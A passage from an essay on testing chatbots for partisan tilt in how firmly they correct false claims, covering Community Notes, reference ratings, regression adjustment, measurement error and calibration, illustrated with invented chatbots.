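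Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, set out the formula. The algorithm counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and it predicts the rating that rater r will give note n as

β₀ + βₙ + βᵣ + θₙ × θᵣ.

Here β₀ is a baseline, βᵣ is how generous the rater is, and θᵣ and θₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a political scale. When the two positions have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, βₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of politics, and X displays the notes with the highest βₙ.

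For example, suppose 80 raters sit at +1 on the scale and 20 sit at −1. All are equally generous, with βᵣ = 0, and the baseline is 0.4. Note A gets helpful ratings from 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, and Note B gets them from all 80 and none of the 20. Majority rule treats the notes alike, because 80% of raters found each one helpful. Ignoring an adjustment that shrinks the estimates, the formula gives Note A a βₙ of 0.4 and a θₙ of 0, since politics made no difference to its ratings. It gives Note B a βₙ of 0.1 and a θₙ of 0.5, so most of that note's support counts as political.

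In the United States, the inferred scale closely matches the left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

### What the notes show about the parties

By this test, Renault and colleagues found 2.3 times as many misleading posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 13,658 notes on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats' posts received enough support for X to display them. Republicans' share of the flagged posts was highest on health, at 81.9%, and lowest on the economy, at 63.7%. Democrats posted more on X than Republicans did, so posting volume does not explain the difference.

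The ratio of 2.3 is the product of two factors. Users proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes succeeded about 1.5 times as often, at 10.41% against 6.78%. After the researchers accounted for the post's topic and for the author's verified status, followers and volume of posts, the odds of success were still 63% higher for a note on a Republican's post.

One objection is that users choose which posts to annotate, just as fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Science 2.0, a science blog, suggests that Democrats may flag Republicans out of "political gamesmanship". Note writers do seem partisan, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that 71.2% of notes lean towards their writers' own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

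Renault and colleagues reply that partisan gaming should produce many weak notes on Republicans' posts, which the bridging algorithm should then reject. Instead, Republicans' posts accounted for 60% of proposed notes and 70% of successful ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Democrats inflated the figures with unfair notes, but it doesn't account for misleading posts by Democrats that nobody annotated.

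The invented figures below reproduce the study's main results, although the two parties publish the same number of misleading posts.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful notes, all on different misleading posts | 690 | 300 |
| Unsuccessful notes | 5,940 | 4,130 |
| Success rate | 10.4% | 6.8% |

For selection to explain the whole difference in this way, the system would have to miss 70% of the Democrats' misleading posts but only 31% of the Republicans'. No study has found a gap that large, but there are signs of a smaller one. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 posts on which at least five users had requested a note. Republicans' posts were more likely to receive one than Democrats' posts, in an analysis that accounted for a GPT model's estimate of how misleading each post was. If those estimates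 were sound, note writers pay somewhat more attention to Republicans' errors than the errors alone would explain.

Deleted posts create another uncertainty. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar partisan gap, with successful notes on 12.9% of annotated posts from right-leaning users and 8.3% of those from left-leaning users, but they could count only posts that still existed in March 2025. By then, 33.4% of posts with successful notes had disappeared, compared with 15.1% of other annotated posts. If left-leaning users are quicker to delete a post after X displays a note on it, the true gap is smaller than the one they measured.

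### Ratings by balanced and Republican-only panels

The study of Twitter suspensions avoids the problem of users choosing what to flag, because the researchers counted the links people shared. Mosleh and his colleagues collected trustworthiness ratings for 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. Users who had shared a Trump hashtag were suspended 4.4 times as often as those who had shared a Biden hashtag, but they had also posted far more links to sites with low ratings.

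The balanced panel had 970 Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The panel gave fairly high ratings to both the conservative *New York Post* and the *New York Times*, and some of its lowest to obscure sites such as Before It's News. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the Republicans' ratings. The Trump group still shared far more links to low-quality sites, so a left-leaning definition of quality can't easily explain the difference.

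The researchers found the same pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023. They caution that people who share political content are not typical of the public, and that the pattern may differ at other times. Reason reports that they also note conservatives may have encountered more misinformation, so the result does not show that conservatives are more inclined to share it.

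The ratings have a more basic limitation as a source of E, which is that they apply to websites rather than individual claims. A site's rating can mislead about a particular story, since unreliable sites can publish true stories and respected newspapers can make mistakes. People may also give obscure sites low ratings just because they haven't heard of them, however accurate the sites are. To get E for a claim, a tester would have to ask the panel about the claim itself.

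Lay people can judge accuracy reasonably well. In *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgements from paid online workers and found that these judgements often matched those of experts. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that politically balanced groups are more accurate than one-sided ones.

Politically balanced groups are least useful for claims that have become tests of party loyalty. Suppose the average Democrat on a panel thinks the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election is 95% likely to be false, and the average Republican thinks it is 40% likely to be false. With equal numbers from each party, E is 0.675, so by this standard a chatbot should hedge by about 0.33 on a claim that courts and auditors have thoroughly refuted. The balanced average measures public opinion, which is far more divided on this claim than the evidence is.

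### What cross-party agreement misses

X usually doesn't display a Community Note when raters split along political lines. A displayed note is therefore good evidence that a post is misleading, because people with opposing politics, including some who probably sympathised with the post, found the correction helpful. The absence of a note is much weaker evidence that a post is accurate. Of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, 12% reached helpful status and 3% were judged unhelpful by raters from across the spectrum. The other 85% never received enough ratings from a diverse group for a decision either way.

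Success rates vary by topic, so the unsettled notes are not a random sample. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 6.9% of notes about the election succeeded, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation succeeded 39% of the time. People from both parties dislike scams, and defending them isn't part of anyone's political identity.

Some of the failed notes were accurate. *Community Notes* (2025), which examines the system across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The report found that 74% of accurate notes debunking election misinformation did not win enough agreement for publication. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system relies on "consensus rather than factuality", and that by setting the threshold for agreement, X decides how much polarising content goes unmoderated.

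The system therefore measures whether both sides accept a correction. Their acceptance closely matches the strength of the evidence when neither side has much at stake, but it can differ greatly from the evidence on the most partisan claims. Suppose a tester set E = 1 for claims with a successful note and E = 0.5 for claims whose notes remained unsettled. If the election fraud claim fell into the unsettled group, a chatbot that flatly corrected it would appear 0.50 too firm. If one party had more such claims than the other, the error would create a false partisan gap. Testers should treat unsettled notes as missing data, even though this leaves them with few of the claims that people argue about most.

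A note's style or sources may also help it succeed. Notes that cite professional fact-checkers reach helpful status 21.3% of the time, well above the average. AI systems also now write some of the notes, which complicates using them to test chatbots. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that in seven months of data, 18.0% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. People still rate the AI-written notes, but a test that used them as the reference could compare a chatbot with text from a very similar model.

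### References that lean in different directions

All these references can be wrong, but not necessarily in the same direction. A left-leaning bias could explain why fact-checkers gave low ratings to the sites that Trump supporters shared, but not why Republicans also rated those sites poorly. For the same reason, disagreement with the claim about corporate power is more convincing from a left-leaning panel of economists than it would be from a right-leaning one.

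The value of agreement between references depends on how independent they are. Two groups that read the same newspapers may repeat the same mistake, and adding a third such group would help little. Community Notes is somewhat independent of fact-checkers, since only 3.5% of proposed notes cite fact-checking articles, but at least a quarter cite established news media. Political balance also does not prevent errors unrelated to politics, such as distrust of unfamiliar websites.

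When references with opposite leanings give different values of E, a tester can still use them to set limits on the true value. Suppose left-leaning fact-checkers rate a set of right-coded claims as 0.20 more certainly false, on average, than a set of left-coded ones, while a panel of Republicans puts the difference at only 0.08. If the fact-checkers overstate the difference and the Republicans understate it, the true figure lies between 0.08 and 0.20.

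Under the rule used for the six-claim example, the chatbot's tilt, d, equals its raw gap plus this difference. If the raw gap were −0.25, the tilt would be between −0.17 and −0.05, so the chatbot would be correcting right-coded claims too firmly by either standard. If the raw gap were −0.15, the tilt would be between −0.07 and +0.05, and the tester would have to decide whose confidence to trust before saying which side the chatbot favoured.

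## Regression adjustment for the strength of the evidence

Once a tester has a hedging score, a party code and a value of E for every claim, a regression can estimate how much of the raw gap remains between claims that the reference considers equally false. The basic model is

H = a + bE + gP + error.

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the chatbot's hedging score for a claim, and E is the reference confidence that the claim is false.
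- P is 1 for a right-coded claim and 0 for a left-coded one.
- a is the predicted hedging on a left-coded claim when E is 0. Claims that a chatbot ought to correct have much higher values of E, so a means little on its own.
- b is the change in hedging as E rises from 0 to 1. It is negative if the chatbot corrects better-refuted claims more firmly.
- g is the adjusted gap, the difference in hedging between right-coded and left-coded claims with the same E. For chatbots A and B, it equals the tilt that earlier formulas called d.
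- The error is the part of the hedging that E and P do not explain, such as a chance choice of words.

Regression software chooses the values of a, b and g that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this model, a tester can get the same answer in two steps. The first is to estimate b by comparing claims only with others from the same side. The second is to subtract the part of the raw gap that the evidence explains:

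g = raw gap − bΔ,

where Δ is the mean E of the right-coded claims minus the mean E of the left-coded ones. In the six-claim example, Δ = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

Within each side, chatbots A and B hedge 0.10 less for each 0.10 rise in E, so b = −1 for both. A's adjusted gap is −0.15 + 0.15 = 0, and B's is −0.20 + 0.15 = −0.05. C hedges by 0.25 on every claim, so its b is 0 and its adjusted gap is 0, the same as its raw gap.

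| Chatbot | Raw gap | b | Adjusted gap | Deviation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.15 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.20 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |

The regression clears A and finds exactly the tilt in B's replies. But it also clears C, which ignores the evidence altogether.

### Chatbots that ignore the evidence

The deviation gap in the last column shows the skew in C. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the warranted hedging, 1 − E, from the actual hedging on each claim, averages the results for each side, and subtracts the left-coded average from the right-coded one. On average, C is 0.05 too firm on the left-coded claims and 0.10 too soft on the right-coded ones, so its deviation gap is +0.15.

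The two measures are related by

deviation gap = g + (1 + b)Δ.

They agree if the chatbot's hedging falls one for one as the evidence gets stronger (b = −1) or if the two sides' claims are equally well refuted on average (Δ = 0). C meets neither condition.

Whether C's result counts as partisan bias is debatable. C applies one rule to everybody, and its deviation gap would have reversed if the left-coded claims had been the better-refuted ones. Jung and colleagues, in their work on police stops, explain a similar distinction in American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means acting with a discriminatory purpose, while disparate impact means having an unjustified adverse effect on a group, whatever the purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court held that a company's high-school diploma requirement for promotion was illegal, even though it applied to all employees, because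 it excluded far more Black employees and had little to do with job performance. C's uniform hedging is comparable because it does not depend on the evidence and gives one side milder corrections than its claims deserve.

New York police officers also responded weakly to the relevant facts. They frisked more than 40% of even the pedestrians least likely to carry a weapon. Jung and colleagues point out that officers could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks by concentrating on the people most likely to be armed.

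The deviation gap also has a weakness, because the tester must decide how much hedging each value of E warrants. Suppose a critic argues that 1 − E calls for too much hedging and that a good chatbot should hedge half as much. By that standard, A hedges too much on both sides, by 0.15 on left-coded claims and 0.075 on right-coded ones, and its deviation gap becomes −0.075. The adjusted gap needs no such standard, so testers should report it together with b and the deviation gap. If b is near zero, the adjusted gap may be small because the chatbot's hedging barely varies with the evidence.

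### Unequal slopes and curved relations

The basic model assumes that any tilt is the same size at every level of evidence. To relax this assumption, the tester adds an interaction, the product of E and P:

H = a + bE + gP + k(E × P) + error.

The gap between the two sides at a given E is now g + kE. A fourth invented chatbot, D, hedges by 1 − E on left-coded claims and by 0.6 − 0.5E on right-coded ones, so g = −0.4 and k = 0.5. Compared with left-coded claims, D hedges 0.10 less on right-coded claims when E is 0.6, the same amount when E is 0.8, and 0.10 more when E is 1. If the claims on both sides were spread evenly between E = 0.6 and E = 1, the basic model would give an adjusted gap of zero, which would hide both differences.

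If the model includes an interaction, g is the gap at E = 0, where there are no claims. Subtracting 0.8 from every value of E before fitting the model makes g the gap at E = 0.8, which is easier to interpret.

Jung and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in the police data. Among people unlikely to carry a weapon, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians, but the order reversed among people more likely to carry one. If most Hispanic pedestrians were low-risk and most Black pedestrians were high-risk, majorities of both groups could say that officers treated them more harshly than equally risky members of the other group. Partisans could make the same complaint about D, so a single average is not enough when the lines cross.

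The relationship between hedging and E may also be nonlinear. Suppose a chatbot hedges by 0.30 when E is below 0.78 and corrects the claim flatly when E is higher, whichever side the claim comes from. On the six claims, its raw gap is −0.10. The best straight line within each side has a slope of −1.5, so the adjusted gap is −0.10 + 0.225 = +0.125, which wrongly indicates a large tilt in favour of the right.

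Sorting the claims into two bins, below and above 0.78, and comparing the sides within each bin gives this chatbot the correct gap of zero. But the same bins would wrongly make chatbot A appear to lean against the right. The right-coded claims have higher values of E within each bin, so A hedges 0.10 less on them in both. Narrower bins would reduce this error but require many more claims. A spline, a flexible smooth curve, removes the need to choose bin boundaries. Jung and colleagues tried a form of straight line, ten bins and a spline, and got similar disparities from all three. If the adjusted gap changes sign between these methods, a tester should not report it as a tilt.

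H also cannot fall below 0, which limits how much tilt it can show. If the warranted hedging on a right-coded claim is 0.02, the gap on that claim can be no lower than −0.02, however far the chatbot leans against the right. A set of almost entirely debunked claims, where the evidence is thorough, would therefore hide much of any tilt against the right, while a tilt in favour of the right would still be visible.

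### Which other variables to control

Besides E, the regression should include variables that affect hedging for reasons unrelated to partisanship and that differ between the two sets of claims. Leaving one out causes omitted-variable bias. For example, a chatbot without web search might hedge 0.10 more on claims about events in the past month, since it has little information about them. If half of the right-coded claims and a tenth of the left-coded ones were that recent, and recency were otherwise unrelated to E, this would add 0.10 × 0.4 = +0.04 to the adjusted gap. The model should therefore include whether a claim is recent, the wording of the question, and the identity that the user states, unless the tester has made them the same for both sides.

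Economists have met this problem in studies of pay, where researchers often treated the unexplained part of the wage gap between men and women as evidence of discrimination. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, calls this a very indirect test and says omitted variables are always a concern.

Adding every available variable to the regression can hide the bias that the tester is trying to measure, because some variables carry that bias. Suppose a chatbot hedges 0.10 less on claims that it has labeled harmful, and it applies this label to 80% of right-coded claims but 20% of equally false left-coded ones. As a result, it hedges 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 less on right-coded claims, and the adjusted gap is −0.06. If the tester adds the harm label to the regression, the gap falls to zero, because the chatbot hedges equally on left-coded and right-coded claims once the label is held fixed. The chatbot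 still hedges less on right-coded claims overall, but the regression now attributes that difference to the label.

In the terms of Cinelli, Forney and Pearl's *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (2020), the harm label would be a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Controlling for a mediator blocks the effect the analyst wants to estimate, and controlling for something the mediator causes blocks part of it. If the harm label makes the chatbot add a link to an official source, for instance, the link is a bad control too. Reply length is also a bad control because it is a result of H (hedging makes replies longer), and controlling for it would generally distort the size of a real gap.

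The police data show how much these choices matter. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the approximate odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white pedestrians.

| What the analysis holds constant | Odds relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 |
| Every variable recorded before the frisk | 1.2 |
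| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2 |

The second row controls for variables such as whether the person made "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for them treats weak reasons for frisking someone as if they were good ones. In the third row, each variable counts only to the extent that it predicts a weapon.

Jung and colleagues also simulated officers who ignored race when deciding whom to frisk. The regression with every control correctly found almost no direct use of race. But Black and Hispanic people's odds of being frisked were still 1.6 and 1.7 times those of equally risky white people, because the simulated officers relied on poor predictors that were more common in those groups. Similarly, a chatbot might never identify a claim's party and still react to vocabulary that is more common on one side.

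A developer might object that harm is a legitimate reason to correct a claim firmly, since a false claim about a medicine can hurt people. Jung and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which finding a weapon near a school might matter more than finding one elsewhere. They allow the analyst to control for such factors but warn that this can reintroduce included-variable bias. A politically balanced panel could rate each claim's potential for harm without seeing the chatbot's label. The tester could then report the gap with and without adjusting for these ratings and let readers decide whether harm justifies the difference.

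No list of controls is complete, so it helps to work out how strong a missing variable would have to be to change the conclusion. Jung and colleagues assumed that a missing variable tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and they still found disparities against Black and Hispanic pedestrians. To check that this test was severe enough, they deleted 20 recorded variables from simulated data and confirmed that the method's range of estimates still included the true disparities. Someone testing chatbots could likewise remove the known controls one at a time and measure how much g changes.

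### Comparing claims within a topic

Claims on the same topic are rarely independent. If a chatbot is unusually cautious about vaccines, its replies to ten vaccine claims will all have errors in the same direction, so they provide less information than replies on ten separate topics. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which widens the margin of error but leaves g unchanged. Evan Miller calculated in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times larger on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times larger on a maths test that repeats each problem in many languages.

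A mixed-effects model is an alternative that estimates how much scores vary between topics and gives each topic its own starting level. Törnberg and Schimmel used one as a check in their study of how chatbots respond to a questioner's politics, with a separate starting level for each survey question and each chatbot.

A tester can also give every topic its own fixed value of a. The regression then compares left-coded and right-coded claims only with others on the same topic, so a general caution about vaccines can't affect g. But a topic with claims from only one side then adds no information about the gap.

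The strictest version compares each claim with itself. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) showed language models the same PolitiFact claim under different invented user profiles and measured how the profile changed the probability of a "false" verdict. The evidence is identical in every comparison, so the analysis needs no value of E. But this design measures bias based on who is speaking. A claim's party code never changes, so a right-coded claim has no P = 0 version for comparison, and the regression cannot estimate g.

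Two of their precautions would be useful in a partisan test. They varied irrelevant details, such as the user's favourite colour, to see how large a difference such details could produce. In their early work, training had changed one model's reaction to a coloured emoji by as much as the effect of the user's job, which was what they were studying. They also excluded models that could not adequately tell true claims from false ones. A partisan test could likewise exclude chatbots like C, whose b is close to zero.

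### Noise in the reference

E is noisy, because another panel of equally qualified people would have given slightly different ratings. Noise in H is mostly harmless if it is unrelated to party, since it only makes the estimates less precise. But noise in E produces a false gap that makes a fair chatbot appear to lean.

Let r be the reliability of E within each side, meaning the share of the variation among claims from the same side that reflects the reference's settled judgement. Noise makes the relation between hedging and evidence look weaker than it is. By the standard formula, which *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) sets out, the estimated slope shrinks from b to br. The regression therefore subtracts too little from the raw gap, which is g + bΔ:

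estimated gap = g + bΔ − brΔ = g + b(1 − r)Δ.

For a fair chatbot with g = 0 and b = −1, a reliability of r = 0.6 and a difference of Δ = 0.15 give

−1 × 0.4 × 0.15 = −0.06.

That is larger than B's real tilt. The false gap always makes a chatbot that follows the evidence look too firm on whichever side has the better-refuted claims. C would still score zero, because its b is 0 and it has no slope to weaken.

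Reliabilities of about this size are realistic. The average of three fact-checkers' ratings of political articles had a reliability of about 0.79. The corresponding r is lower because it excludes the difference between the two sides, which the 0.79 includes as real variation. With the values of E in the six-claim example, an overall reliability of 0.79 corresponds to an r of about 0.67. At that r, a fair chatbot would have an adjusted gap of about −0.05, indistinguishable from B's.

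*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses the example of swimming pool drownings, which rise with ice cream sales because both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between sales and drownings was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed it. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. The false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

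Testing more claims makes this problem worse, because the false gap stays the same size while the margin of error shrinks. A test with enough claims to detect a real gap of 0.05 four times out of five would detect a false gap of −0.06 even more often.

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that error rates were highest at moderate reliability, which would mean that improving a very poor measure could raise the error rate. A later paper, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, concludes that this pattern is an artefact, and its derivation drops the assumption that all the variables are equally reliable. In a partisan test, the party code can be exact even if E is not, and under the formula above the false gap shrinks steadily as r rises.

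Measurement error can mislead researchers even in controlled experiments. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) repeated three classic experiments with students at the California Institute of Technology and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for this error. They warn that researchers may report old effects as new because they controlled for them badly. According to Healy's (2026) lecture slides in *ExpEcon Methods*, one of the paper's examples is the finding that men are more willing than women to compete, which attitudes to risk and overconfidence can explain.

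### Remedies for noise

The most direct remedy is to collect more ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, using nine fact-checkers instead of three would raise the overall reliability on political articles from 0.79 to 0.92. In the six-claim example, r would rise from about 0.67 to 0.86, and the false gap would shrink from −0.05 to −0.02.

A tester who knows r can correct the gap by dividing the estimated slope by r. With r = 0.6, A's estimated slope is −0.6, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the true slope of −1 and an adjusted gap of zero. Using a value of r that is too high corrects only part of the error. If the tester believed r was 0.8, the slope would be −0.75 and A would still have a gap of about −0.04.

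Regression calibration applies the same correction to each claim before the analysis. It replaces a noisy value of E with a best guess closer to the average for the claim's side. If right-coded claims average 0.85 and r is 0.6, a right-coded claim with E = 0.95 becomes 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.91. The tester needs to use each side's own average, because moving every claim towards the overall average would shrink Δ along with the noise and leave the false gap in place.

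To estimate r, the tester needs a second, independent set of ratings for at least some of the claims. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) tests the method on simulated studies of 400 people, with repeat measurements for 25 to 400 of them, and finds that its performance depends on the size of that subset. The method also covers correlated errors in H and E, which could arise if the same language model graded the hedging and helped to rate the evidence, and misread the same claims both times.

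The tester can also use the second set of ratings as an instrument, a variable that separates real variation in E from noise. If the two panels work independently, their noise is unrelated, so the tester keeps only the part of the first panel's ratings that the second panel's ratings predict. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) finds that the usual calculations are trustworthy for this purpose if reliability is reasonably high. The approach fails if the panels make the same mistakes, for instance because they relied on the same flawed article.

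Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the reference's settled judgement as a hidden quantity and estimate it from several ratings. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* describes another option, a test of whether the gap is larger than noise alone would produce. In simulations, the test kept false alarms close to 5%, though it was more likely to miss weak effects when the control was unreliable.

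Noise also limits the benefit of comparing claims within topics. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* simulates sibling studies and finds that noise weakened the estimates more in comparisons between siblings than across the whole sample. In the extreme case, the siblings did not truly differ, so every recorded difference between them was noise. Claims on one topic may likewise have similar true values of E. This would lower r and leave more of a false gap if the two sides still differed on average.

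The deviation gap does not have this problem because it uses only the average E on each side, and random errors tend to cancel in an average. With noisy but unbiased ratings, A would still have a deviation gap close to zero. If a tester finds an adjusted gap of −0.06 and a deviation gap of zero, noise is one likely explanation, but a chatbot with a real tilt and a weak response to evidence could produce the same numbers.

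### A reference that leans

More ratings do not help if the reference makes the same error throughout one side's claims. Suppose the reference sets E too high by an amount s on every right-coded claim and is correct about left-coded ones. The correct value is then the reference's E minus sP. Substituting this into the model gives

H = a + b(E − sP) + gP + error = a + bE + (g − bs)P + error,

so the estimated gap is g − bs. With b = −1, this is simply g + s, which is why fact-checkers who rated right-coded claims 0.05 too harshly would hide B's tilt.

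A developer could use the same formula to defend B. The reference would account for the whole measured gap of −0.05 if s were −0.05, meaning that the reference was too lenient towards right-coded claims. On an evenly spaced PolitiFact scale, where each grade is worth 0.2, that would happen if the fact-checkers had rated one in four right-coded claims one grade too generously. For a chatbot that responded half as strongly to the evidence (b = −0.5), s would have to be −0.10 to explain the same gap.

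Critics usually say that fact-checkers are too harsh on the right, which would make s positive. B's true tilt would then be larger than the measured one, reaching −0.10 if s were 0.05. A left lean among fact-checkers therefore can't account for evidence that a chatbot corrects the right too firmly, though it can account for evidence that a chatbot goes easy on the right.

An error that affects every claim on one side does not average out, so it shifts the deviation gap by the full amount s.

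### When the chatbot has learned from the reference

A chatbot may take its view of a claim from the reference itself. Fact-checks and expert surveys are on the public web, so they may be in a chatbot's training data, and a chatbot with web search can look them up while replying. If the reference has a partisan lean, the chatbot can pick up the same lean.

If a chatbot follows such a reference exactly, so that H = 1 − E with E taken from the reference, its adjusted gap and deviation gap are both zero. Its corrections contain all of the reference's error, but neither measure detects this, because both compare the chatbot with that same reference.

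If a chatbot simply follows PolitiFact's rating, random errors in the rating create no false gap. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) explains the same point for a doctor who chooses a treatment using an imperfect test result. Controlling for that result is sufficient, even though it is inaccurate, because the treatment depended on the result and not on the patient's true condition. In the chatbot's case, the regression correctly finds that the chatbot has added no tilt of its own to the ratings, but it does not show whether the ratings themselves are fair.

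Testers can reduce the overlap by asking a panel to rate new claims and keeping the ratings private until the chatbot has replied. The panel might still share the chatbot's sources, but the chatbot could not have copied the panel's ratings. Comparing replies with and without web search would show how much of a gap comes from what the chatbot finds online. However, without search a chatbot may hedge only because it has no information on a new claim, and its replies still reflect its training. The most useful check is a second reference with a different political lean, since a chatbot cannot match both references where they disagree.

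### How many claims a test needs

The number of claims required depends mainly on the size of the gap, δ, and on σ, the standard deviation of the errors. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number needed on each side is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If σ is 0.2, an assumption for illustration, detecting a gap of 0.05 requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2²/0.05², or about 250 claims per side. Detecting a gap of 0.025 would require four times as many, about 1,000.

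This formula assumes that the two sides have the same average E. The more the sides differ, the harder it is to separate the effect of party from the effect of evidence. If the claims followed the pattern in the six-claim example, where party accounts for 46% of the variation in E, the tester would need 250/(1 − 0.46), or about 460 a side. Selecting claims with similar values of E on both sides would lower this number and also reduce the false gap caused by noise.

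Related claims raise the required number of claims further. That number grows with the square of the standard error, so if clustering doubled the standard error, the tester would need four times as many claims in similar groups.

Asking about each claim several times reduces the number of claims needed, but only up to a point. Suppose half of the error variance of 0.04 comes from chance differences between replies to the same claim. Averaging four replies per claim would cut that half from 0.02 to 0.005, and the number of claims needed on each side would fall from about 250 to about 157. Even with unlimited replies, it could not fall below about 125. A tester who asks about 25 claims ten times each still has only 25 claims, and Miller warns against treating the 250 replies as independent. He also advises against making the results look steadier by lowering the model's temperature, the setting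 that controls how much its replies vary, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

Comparing many chatbots requires a further correction. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would, on average, flag one of every 20 chatbots that have no tilt. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, adjusts for the number of comparisons and includes tools for clustering and estimating sample sizes.

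## Calibration compared across left-coded and right-coded claims

Regression compares how much a chatbot hedges on left-coded and right-coded claims with the same level of evidence. A calibration test, modelled on Becker's outcome test for loans, instead takes claims that the chatbot hedged equally and compares how certain each side's claims are according to the reference.

### Calibration with yes-or-no and graded references

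A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she predicts an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated chatbot calls false with 80% confidence should be false.

This version needs a yes-or-no answer for every claim, and the test must include some true claims. If every claim is false, any hedging will count as underconfidence.

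With a graded reference, the average value of E takes the place of the share of claims that are false. The chatbot's expressed confidence that a claim is false is 1 − H, so claims that it corrects with a confidence of 0.80 should have an average E of 0.80. The error on a claim is

error = (1 − H) − E.

The error is positive when the chatbot is overconfident and its correction too firm, and negative when it is underconfident and its correction too soft.

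### The procedure

1. Sort the claims into bins by expressed confidence, such as 0.70 to 0.80.
2. Within each bin, average the confidence and E separately for left-coded and right-coded claims.
3. Subtract the average E from the average confidence on each side, and keep the sign.
4. Subtract the right-coded error from the left-coded error. The result is the calibration gap for that bin.
5. Average the gaps across bins, giving more weight to bins with more claims.

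If both sides have the same average confidence in a bin, step 4 gives the mean E of the right-coded claims minus that of the left-coded claims. A positive gap, like a positive adjusted gap, means that the chatbot was too lenient to the right.

Comparing E directly, without step 3, can mislead when the bins are wide. In the six-claim example, chatbot A is perfectly calibrated. Its bin from 0.70 to 0.90 contains two left-coded claims with an average E of 0.75 and two right-coded claims with an average of 0.80. The difference of 0.05 looks like leniency to the right, but A was also 0.05 more confident about the right-coded claims. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the same problem with risk scores. Even when a score is well calibrated, two groups can have different outcome rates above a cut-off because their scores are spread differently above it.

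The table gives the average errors for the three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Confidence, left | E, left | Error, left | Confidence, right | E, right | Error, right | Left error minus right error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 | +0.15 |

The last column covers all six claims and equals the deviation gap. Comparing only claims with equal confidence gives the same results here. B corrected Left 3 and Right 1, whose values of E are 0.80 and 0.75, with a confidence of 0.80, so its calibration gap is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05. C corrected every claim with a confidence of 0.75, so its gap is 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15. Unlike the regression, the calibration test detects C's skew.

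The most common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), would not show this. It takes the absolute difference between average confidence and average accuracy in each bin, then averages the results. C's claims all fall in one bin, where the average confidence is 0.75 and the average E is 0.775. Its ECE is only 0.025 because the errors on the two sides mostly cancel out. Calculating ECE separately for each party would give errors of 0.05 and 0.10, but would not show that they are in opposite directions.

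Testers should report the calibration error on each side as well as the gap between them, because a chatbot that was overconfident by 0.10 on both sides would have a gap of zero.

### When a fair chatbot makes random errors

Suppose a fair chatbot tries to match the evidence but sometimes misjudges it or chooses its words carelessly. Its confidence is then

1 − H = E + random error,

where the error has nothing to do with party. Let ρ be the reliability of its confidence, meaning the share of the variation within each side that reflects E. If ρ is 0.7, the other 30% is error.

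When this chatbot is surer than usual about a claim, part of the extra confidence is probably error. The best estimate of E therefore lies between the expressed confidence and the average for the claim's side:

expected E = side's mean E + ρ × (confidence − side's mean E).

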